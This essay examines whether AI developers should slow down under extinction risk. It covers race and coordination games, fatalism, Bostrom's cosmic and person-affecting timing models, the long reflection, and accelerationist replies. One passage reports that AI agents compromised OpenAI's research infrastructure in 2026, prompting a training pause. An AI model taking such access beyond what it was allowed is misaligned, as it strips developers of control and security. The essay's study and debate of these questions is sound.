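# Slow AI Development and the Pressure to Race Under the Risk of Extinction

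## What slow AI development means and why developers hurry

Slow AI development means advancing artificial intelligence less quickly than money, hardware and talent would allow, so that safety work can keep up. Many of its supporters think advanced AI could kill everyone. Some developers share this fear but still build AI as fast as they can, because they expect a less careful rival to get there first. Katja Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, and nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that machines with high-level intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction (*AI Is Not an Arms Race*, TIME, 2023). In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies continued to build AI.

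An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes it from a catastrophic risk, which might strike a tenth of the world's population but from which the survivors could recover. The difference matters for the pace of AI development because people can study a catastrophe afterward and write better rules, but nobody would be able to do so after an existential disaster, so any precaution has to come beforehand.

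People worry most about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable and matches the most competent humans in all areas. Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable systems of their time, do both capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm or escape human direction. Much safety research concerns alignment, which is getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Capability and safety research overlap in practice, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is both safer and easier to sell.

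### Pacing, pauses and permanent halts

Pacing means advancing capabilities more slowly than is possible while safety work continues at full strength. A pause stops capability research until a set date or until some condition is met, while a permanent halt includes no plan to restart. People who care about humanity's long-term prospects can support pacing or a pause and still reject a permanent halt, because never building superintelligence would be a drastic and permanent loss if the best futures depend on it.

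A toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows how slower AI development is supposed to improve safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses it to argue against hurrying. The model compares the capability frontier, the level of AI that a developer has built so far, with the safety range, the highest level that the developer could handle safely. Development is safe as long as the safety range stays above the frontier. Pacing slows the frontier's rise, and a pause holds it still while the safety range catches up. Tests for dangerous behaviour help only if the developer can act on a bad result. Much of safety research therefore presupposes that the developer can stop.

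Advocates of speed reasonably reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study and work with, so slowing frontier development also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit, but respond that racing leaves less time at each step. If racing doubles the speed of development, a model that would have been the best available for twelve months is the best for six, and researchers have half as long to learn from it before a stronger one replaces it. Laws, treaties and public debate also take time, and better models do little to speed them up.

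A small example of a pause came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company had discovered in July that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had compromised its research infrastructure. Other research continued. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) also reports that the company put extra security restrictions on its Astra model in August. In the analysed training workloads, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore barely slow a company down, so a proposal for a pause needs to specify what happens to the computing power it frees.

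### Two games with different answers

A race is a contest in which finishing first brings an advantage and being careful takes time. The usual argument for joining one has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present it for two developers, A and B, with the payoffs below, where A's payoff comes first in each box.

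| Prisoner's dilemma | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by going slowly and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Trust doesn't help, because even a developer who is certain the other will go slowly gets more by racing.

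The 4 represents a very large prize. Those who favour racing often assume that the first developer of AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this view understates the danger of a race, and in a revised table they cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. The dilemma remains because 1 is still more than 0. Resolving it requires a change in the reward for racing alone.

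Grace's essay gives a reason that reward might be much smaller. She imagines a crowd standing on thin ice, who could all reach abundant riches on the far shore by stepping carefully. One person sees that a sprint might break the ice and drown everyone, but reasons, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob", who might go for it anyway. Somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but if the ice breaks, the fastest runner drowns with the rest. Grace writes that with AI, the winner may be the AI itself.

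Grace assigns no payoffs to her crowd scenario, but the prisoner's dilemma resembles it after one change, which is that any racing exposes everyone to, say, a 50% risk of a catastrophe worth 0. The expected payoff then falls from 4 to 2 for racing alone and from 2 to 1 for mutual racing.

| Coordination game | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

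If B goes slowly, A now does better to go slowly too, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still does better to race, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. There are two equilibria, one in which both go slowly and one in which both race, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B going slowly. A's expected payoff is 3*q* from going slowly and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing, so A does better to go slowly when *q* is above one half. Talks, inspections and public commitments can make a real difference here, because they can raise each developer's estimate of this probability above one half.

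If racing carries a risk *p* of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *p*), which falls below the payoff of 3 for both developers going slowly once *p* passes 25%. This calculation treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is scored at −4 instead, the threshold drops to 12.5%. The exact figures mean little, but they show that developers can disagree about racing because they estimate the risk differently. A developer who puts the risk at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race, while one who puts it at 40% is in a coordination game.

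Grace lists other factors that could change whether racing makes sense, including how much safety a slower pace adds, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, and how much the danger grows when another party speeds up. The last of these could make racing a mistake even against a rival who is already racing. If extinction is still valued at −4, and one racer brings a 50% risk of it while two bring 90%, then staying slow while the rival races is worth −2 on average, and joining in is worth −3.4. Formal race models, beginning with "Racing to the Precipice", replace the two choices with a continuous range of levels of care.

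The thin-ice picture probably fits the danger of losing control of AI better than the arms race does, because that danger would fall on everyone. It fits developers' motives less well. Grace observes that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. They would keep the rewards of being first while most of the harm would fall on other people, which pushes the payoffs back towards the prisoner's dilemma.

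Grey and Segerie describe how this could work inside an industry. One company shortens its safety tests to release a product sooner, and its rivals do the same to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same market positions as before, but spending less on safety than they would like. Drug companies also compete hard on time, yet they seldom race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can refuse a product, courts can award damages and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. Outside rules like these change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 2 for racing would make going slowly the better choice whatever the rival did.

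### Three beliefs that pass for fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that one's choices cannot change the outcome. In arguments about AI, people use the word for at least three different beliefs, and people who share one of these beliefs can act in opposite ways.

The most common reason for racing is the belief that AI will be built anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to build it first. The same belief can also lead a researcher to give up on the subject, or a campaigner to demand strict laws for a technology that is on its way. The founder of a careful company is not strictly a fatalist, since the plan assumes that it matters a great deal who builds AI and how. Not all developers treat the course of the technology as fixed, either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without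 human help, as "not inevitable", but adds that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

Others believe that doom is certain. If nothing can prevent it, caution is pointless, and an ambitious engineer may as well enjoy the salary and excitement while they last. Someone else with the same belief might quit to spend the remaining years with family, or protest without hope of success because they think it is wrong to take part. But a person who thinks superintelligence would certainly kill everyone *if anyone built it* is fatalistic only about what happens afterwards, and has a very strong reason to try to stop people from building it.

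The belief that "my own choice makes no difference" concerns one person's influence, and an optimist can hold it too. It may lead an engineer to take a job at a frontier developer because someone equally able would otherwise fill it, or a voter to ignore the issue. It can also lead people to join a protest movement, since thousands acting together can do what one person cannot. People who hold this belief tend to mistake a small effect for none. A choice that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves, on average, about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. And if every engineer at every company reasons that someone else would take the job, their combined decisions produce the race that each of them considers beyond their control.

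### AI that speeds up AI research

The pace of AI development became an urgent matter in 2026 because AI had begun to do a good part of the research that produces its successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports on tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. Without human intervention, agents in October completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents were far better at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%). Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic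 and found models improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the gain, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

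In Carlsmith's model, this kind of acceleration makes the capability frontier advance faster. It may also raise the safety range, since an automated researcher can work on alignment, which is one of OpenAI's stated reasons for building one. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but concedes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Others in the industry also called for pacing that year.

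Whether developers should heed calls to slow down, and whether they will, depends on three questions. Does fatalism make people more reckless or more careful? Do people alive today have a duty to the long-term future to go slowly, even when they lose something by waiting? And does competition reduce investment in safety?

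## Bostrom's argument that safety outweighs delay on a cosmic scale

The best-known argument that people owe it to the distant future to go slowly starts with what humanity loses by waiting. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so each year that humanity delays spreading through space, it loses resources that could have supported happy lives.

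Bostrom counts roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He estimates that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for about a century, humanity forgoes 10³⁸ lives per century of delay, or about 10²⁹ every second. Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans alone, for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. With ten billion humans around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

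By these figures, settling space one second sooner would add at least ten trillion lives, far more than any ordinary charity could save. Bostrom considers but rejects the inference that speed is therefore more valuable than almost anything else, because it leaves out the chance that humanity never settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that an existential catastrophe would lose entirely. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, and that utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing should focus on minimising existential risk.

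Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, which he thought much smaller than the loss from extinction. Later writers often use it for the loss from extinction, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

### How much delay a percentage point is worth

Bostrom gives the ten-million-year figure without showing the working, but a simple model reproduces it. Suppose the future can last *T* years and is equally valuable in each of them, and that humanity has a probability *P* of reaching it. A delay of *D* years removes that many years from the start and adds none at the end, so the expected value is *P*(*T* − *D*). If the delay also raises the probability of success by Δ, it breaks even when

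(*P* + Δ)(*T* − *D*) = *PT*, which gives *D* = *T*Δ / (*P* + Δ).

If the future would last a billion years and delay raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, the longest delay worth accepting is exactly ten million years. If the baseline chance is lower, the acceptable delay is longer, because one percentage point is a larger proportional gain.

| Length of the future | One point more, from 10% | One point more, from 50% | One point more, from 99% |
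|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 91 million years | 20 million years | 10 million years |
| 1 million years | 91,000 years | 20,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 910 years | 200 years | 100 years |
| 100 years | 9 years | 2 years | 1 year |

With a billion years ahead and even odds of survival, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by one in 200 million. With a million years ahead, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, the pause has to raise that chance by one in 200,000. For someone who looks only one century ahead, it has to raise it by more than five percentage points. That standard is demanding but not absurd for a technology that many researchers think could kill everyone.

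Waiting also reduces how much of the universe humanity could ever reach, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of range. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates this loss at about one part in five billion per year and concludes that it does not justify "a grand strategy of haste". At that rate, a century of waiting would reduce what humanity could reach by one part in 50 million.

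### What the sum depends on

The calculation counts people who will never exist if humanity dies out. This fits the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them. Bostrom thinks a weaker premise is enough, namely that some significant part of what matters adds up in this way. He concedes that the conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which considers only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On that view, speed has to be weighed against safety, because people alive today might not live to enjoy advanced technology unless it arrives soon.

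Bostrom's argument also assumes that the future would be good. He calls this a weak assumption, because most people think ordinary lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle space could presumably provide lives at least that good. Lukas Gloor, who writes on ethical views that prioritise preventing suffering, is less confident. A common reply to such views is that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether to expand. In a passage reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), Gloor answers that wise and careful descendants would avoid most of the terrible outcomes. He worries more about futures in which such people never gain control, which survival alone would not prevent.

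Discounting weakens Bostrom's argument more than his paper suggests. At a discount rate of 1% per year and a baseline chance of 50%, an extra percentage point is worth a delay of two years, compared with 20 million years without discounting. Bostrom writes that delay would still cause an enormous loss if later benefits were discounted somewhat, which is plausible, but his argument that safety outweighs delay needs a rate of almost zero. Utilitarians commonly accept such a rate for wellbeing, since they see no reason why a person's happiness should count for less because of its date.

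Bostrom's paper ranks safety above speed where the two conflict, but whether delaying AI would make anyone safer is a separate question. The answer depends largely on the kind of danger. Transition risk comes from the step to a more powerful technology, and careful preparation can reduce it. State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous technology exists, so waiting increases it if the new technology would have removed the danger. Suppose nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per year, and safe superintelligence would end that risk. A 20-year delay then adds about two percentage points of risk, so it lowers the total risk only if it makes the arrival of superintelligence safer by more than that. If superintelligence would not change those other dangers, they are no reason to hurry.

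The last requirement is that humanity later becomes very safe. *What is existential security*, an essay on the EA Forum, quotes an example from Ord in which the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in each period if none has happened yet, stays at 1% per century. Humanity would then last another 10,000 years on average. On that assumption, an extra percentage point of survival now would justify a delay of one or two centuries, depending on the baseline, compared with ten million years in Bostrom's argument. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this dependence to challenge the value of reducing existential risk more broadly. Ord's answer is that the risk could keep falling. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century, humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He thinks this is achievable because good institutions reduce the risk in many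 centuries at once, and because the supply of dangerous new technologies may eventually run out. The largest figures in Bostrom's argument therefore depend on a hope about institutions that nobody has built yet.

### Who may risk everyone's life

The case for restraint need not rely on the distant future. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) is sympathetic to longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions. But he has come to regard it as an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone now alive. He also distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by vast populations. With some of Bostrom's larger estimates of future lives, a risk of 10⁻³⁰ would amount to trillions of expected deaths, so this reasoning would forbid even crossing a street.

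Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a rising bridge with a family in the car. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone on board. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. The risk in Altman's case was unknown, far more lives were at stake, and he had not asked the people he might endanger. Häggström thinks each difference calls for more restraint. The comparison is weakest on the benefits, since people who expect AI to end disease will not consider five minutes saved a comparable gain. Häggström grants that AI's benefits are far greater, but holds that the possible harm still exceeds them by many orders of magnitude.

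The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström declines to name a figure, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He warns against applying such a limit to each product separately. If every major release carried a 2% chance of ending the world, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

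It is also unclear who could give permission. Doctors need informed consent from each patient, but technical progress would stop if every person on Earth could veto a new technology in the same way. Häggström therefore asks for a democratic mandate rather than individual consent. The mandate would have to be won in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A slow pace also exposes people to dangers they never agreed to, including diseases that AI might have cured, but that strengthens the case for deciding the pace publicly rather than letting a company decide it alone.

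A small group has made such a decision before. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, considered whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, though they described further work as "highly desirable" in their written analysis. The project went ahead with the test in July 1945. The physicists were right, but nobody outside the secret programme had a say in the decision.

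### Adolescence and the long reflection

A public decision about the pace of AI requires people to think about what humanity as a whole should do. The astronomer Carl Sagan had prompted such thinking by describing the present as humanity's technological adolescence, a stage at which a species has great power and little judgement. A commentary he recorded for the tenth anniversary of his television series *Cosmos* appears online as *Our Technological Adolescence*. In it he was encouraged that walls between ideological rivals had fallen. Sagan also believed that humanity has an obligation, both to itself and to the universe it came from, to survive.

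In the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020), Ord develops an idea he credits to Sagan, that humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom. If humanity lasts a million years, as other species often do, it is now a fifth of the way through its life. Ord compares it to a teenager who is strong enough to get into serious trouble but seldom thinks beyond the next few hours.

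In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then hold a long reflection on what it wants to become, and only afterwards take the large, irreversible steps that would fulfil its potential, such as settling other galaxies or remaking human biology. He told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books, that the reflection could last for centuries and would be a public conversation that people could join or ignore.

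Bostrom's arithmetic supports this order too. On a billion-year scale, 10,000 years of reflection takes one part in 100,000 of the time, so it is worthwhile if it improves the expected result by more than 0.001%. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, has suggested reflecting for 10,000 years or even a million. In an interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill points out that Aristotle defended slavery, though he thought harder about ethics than almost anyone of his time. People today probably hold some belief that later generations will find just as appalling, and a civilisation that spread across the galaxy too early would take that belief with it.

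In the 2020 podcast, Ord advised against trying to slow technology down. He thought it would be easy if humanity acted as one, but if a single country held back, others might move ahead and create just as much risk. By pushing for a slowdown, the few people who cared about the long-term future would also alienate those they hoped to persuade. He preferred to work on wisdom and on institutions that help countries cooperate. His reasons were practical, and he had no objection in principle to a slowdown that countries could agree on. He was also speaking about technology in general, well before the heads of AI companies began to call for a slower pace.

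### Hanson's objection and the reply

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*, thinks the proposal would require something close to tyranny. He argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Millions of small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they change a society so much that the result is extremely hard to undo. Governments could perhaps prevent nuclear war or engineered plagues with a few narrow agreements. But they would have to supervise almost everything people do to stop all irreversible change for centuries, and Hanson thinks such a system should be called a world government.

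Hanson also doubts that the reflection would ever end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values would come to think it normal and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could block the decision indefinitely. Felix Stocker, an earlier critic whom Hanson quotes, asked why anyone who could keep up a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years would want to stop.

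Stagnation might make the reflection worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, another EA Forum essay, argues that commerce, engineering and even war reward careful thinking because they punish people who misunderstand the world. It also argues that without growth, people can gain only at one another's expense, and they use moral arguments to fight over who deserves what. The essay recommends reflecting while humanity expands. Expansion would keep testing people's ideas against reality, but humanity might lose the option the reflection was meant to protect, since a settlement many light years away may be impossible to call back.

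Ord's defenders answer that Hanson has attacked a much stricter plan than the one in *The Precipice*. Ord writes there that "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold" and compares the period to the Renaissance. MichaelA, replying to a reader who feared a totalitarian world state, says humanity would need to avoid only actions that might be major and irreversible mistakes. Ord expects a minimum of binding international rules to work better than a single world government, which he thinks could increase existential risk. The defenders are right that Ord's plan does not call for a frozen society, though MacAskill's early interviews came closer to describing one than Ord's book does. They leave open who would decide which actions are irreversible and how anyone would stop a determined group from taking them.

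The proposal has since become looser. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the long reflection as one possible form of a more general aim, a society well placed to reach a very good future. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay from the same year, accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years and suggests that advanced AI might do more useful thinking in a few years than humans could in a thousand. But AI would also speed up the decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, imagines a century of technical progress squeezed into a decade. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and the paper predicts that by default there would be no time for extended deliberation. A fast transition could therefore be over before the reflection began, unless someone slowed it down.

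Hanson does allow for brief slowdowns in a few fields to give people more time before especially important decisions. A temporary slowdown of frontier AI could fall within that exception, so his objection to the long reflection is not by itself an argument against pacing.

### Cosmic arguments for haste

Effective accelerationists, part of an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to found in 2022, see the same immense future as a reason to hurry. They hold that physics favours systems which capture more and more energy, that intelligence spreading to the stars continues this process, and that people should help it along. Bostrom's opening image of suns heating "empty rooms" fits their view. But a process isn't good just because physics favours it, and if the future could last a billion years, even a tiny gain in safety would justify a long delay. To resist Bostrom's conclusion,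 an accelerationist can argue that slowing down brings no such gain, or that it creates new dangers, such as a government strong enough to control all computing.

Many in the movement also disagree about what would count as failure, because they feel no special loyalty to biological humans and would welcome machines as successors. Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" and not humans in particular, so an AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy minds might not count as an existential catastrophe. Ord is stricter, and accepts digital "rightful heirs" to humanity only if they could fulfil the potential that humans have. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI would meet that condition, or whether it would have any experiences at all. On most of these views, a galaxy of machines that feel nothing would be worth no more than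 an empty one. This uncertainty gives even people who would welcome machine successors a reason to wait.

A more cautious argument for speed comes from longtermists who fear that humanity will never build advanced AI. Without it, they argue, people might survive on Earth for another 100,000 years, never reach the stars, and die out in a natural disaster. If that future contained only a billionth of the possible value, the loss would be almost as great as extinction this century. A pause is therefore risky too, because it could become permanent.

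The model above can give an upper limit on how much of that risk is acceptable. Suppose AI built at full speed has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a pause would cut this to 10%. With a pause, the chance of a good outcome rises from 80% to 90% if development restarts, but falls to nearly zero if it never does. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 11%. If the pause would cut the risk of catastrophe only to 19%, the limit drops to about 1.2%. So people who fear stagnation have good reason to ask how a pause would end before they support it.

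## The cost of delay to people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing or disease. If superintelligence could cure both, each day of delay would mean more deaths, so even people who fear no rival have a reason to hurry. Bostrom (2026) states this case most fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His earlier "Astronomical Waste" put safety far above speed for the sake of future generations, but the new paper takes the person-affecting view and counts only people alive now.

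Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a heart operation, whereas critics of AI companies often compare it to Russian roulette. In his analogy, the patient will probably die within months without surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but it might also allow many more years of life. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only if the patient is likely to survive until one is available.

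### How much safety a year has to buy

Around 62 million people die each year, about 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that superintelligence, if it goes well, would give each survivor a very long life of *L* years, and that launching it today would kill everyone with probability *p*. A person alive now can then expect (1 − *p*)*L* more years from a launch today. If developers wait a year, that person has a 0.75% chance of dying first, but safety research lowers the risk by Δ, so the expectation becomes 0.9925(1 − *p* + Δ)*L*. The two are equal when

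Δ ≈ 0.75 percentage points × (1 − *p*).

If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay must reduce it by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. The required reduction falls to a little under 0.4 points at a 50% risk and less than 0.1 at 90%. It falls because, when the risk is high, people who die during the delay lose only a small chance of a long life.

For someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, delay is almost entirely harmful. If the risk is 0.1%, a year of research can reduce it by at most 0.1 percentage points, which saves far fewer lives in expectation than the year's delay loses. Even if that year made AI perfectly safe, the delay would be worthwhile only if the risk had been above 0.75%. This reasoning is sound for people who count only the living and are confident in their low estimate. But many researchers in Grace's survey put the risk far higher,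 and for anyone who counts future generations, a reduction of 0.1 points is an enormous gain.

Whether a delay is in someone's interest also depends on their age. In rich countries an 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, so if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a one-year delay has to lower it by about four percentage points to benefit that person. For a healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.07%, the required reduction is less than 0.06 points. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Bostrom infers that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date.

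Bostrom considers an opposing view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. That view would favour the young and a longer wait. He rejects it because people mostly lose interest in extra years when those years bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might prevent.

### Bostrom's model of the best launch date

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

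Developers could also launch later, once the risk has fallen. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate *m*₀ = 1/40 per year before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances. Someone alive today can expect this many years from a launch at time *t*:

*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)]/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*)[1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*)]/*m*₁.

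The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today. The table gives some of Bostrom's results, where "yearly progress" is the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety research removes.

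| Yearly progress | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A long delay is unnecessary if safety research moves very quickly, because the work is soon done. If research is very slow, too many people die during the delay for too little added safety.

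These results depend heavily on the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year, which Bostrom chose because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live. The actual rate is about 0.75%, less than a third of that, because most people face little danger of dying until late in life. A successful launch would rejuvenate the survivors, so the harm from a short delay is the number of people who die during it, and the actual rate measures that better. Using 0.75% in the formula raises the best delay for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress from eight months to about eleven years. The exact figure would be somewhat lower, because people would age while they waited and die at a rising rate.

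A larger benefit also shortens the best delay, but only up to a point. In the same case, with Bostrom's own death rate, the best delay is again about eleven years if success raises life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. It falls to eight months for a life of 1,400 years, and only slightly further, to five months, if success means living forever.

Bostrom then adds assumptions about how people value their lives. With a discount rate of 3% a year, distant centuries count for little, and the best delay for a starting risk of 50% and 1% yearly progress rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls back to zero. If each extra year of life also matters a little less than the one before, it is about four years. The planner in this last version still accepts a high risk. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% yearly progress, the planner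 waits eight years and then launches at a risk of 21%, compared with about 17% for one trigger pull in Russian roulette.

### A pause once the system exists

Safety research will probably speed up once a system close to superintelligence exists. Researchers now have to guess what superintelligence will look like, but they could test such a system directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of rapid progress at that stage, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. For about four months after AGI arrives, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. The best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years before deployment if the risk today is 50%, or for five years if it is 95%.

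If the planner can also speed up the work that comes before AGI, the best plan in the 50% case is to reach AGI at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy relies on the burst of progress, for which he has no measurements, and on the developer's ability to hold back a finished and extremely valuable system.

He also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from safety tests. Riskier systems fail these tests more often. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results allow an earlier launch. Tests are therefore useful both to people who want speed and to people who want caution, provided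 that whoever runs them will act on the results.

A longer pause would also be worthwhile if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, because fewer people would die during it. One reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom tests this possibility without estimating how likely it is. Another argued that less general AI systems could bring many of the medical benefits without the autonomy that makes superintelligence dangerous. If so, the 170,000 daily deaths are a much stronger reason to build medical AI quickly than to hurry with other kinds of AI.

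Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Computer chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so capabilities could jump when it ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause and take extra precautions, since that pause would end when a competitor caught up, but he puts the current lead at only a few months.

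### State risk, transition risk and faster growth

Delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other causes of extinction. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares this state risk, which builds up for as long as a danger exists, with the transition risk of creating superintelligence. McAleese uses Ord's estimates for asteroids, natural pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage to put the state risk at about 0.003% per year. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

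Ordinary deaths thus weigh far more heavily against delay than state risk does, at 0.75% a year compared with 0.003%. Even so, McAleese's guess favours waiting if only people alive now count, because at a 50% risk of extinction, a year of delay has to lower that risk by just under 0.4 percentage points to outweigh the deaths in that year. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, it would have to lower the risk by 1.25 points, and the same guess would favour launching at once.

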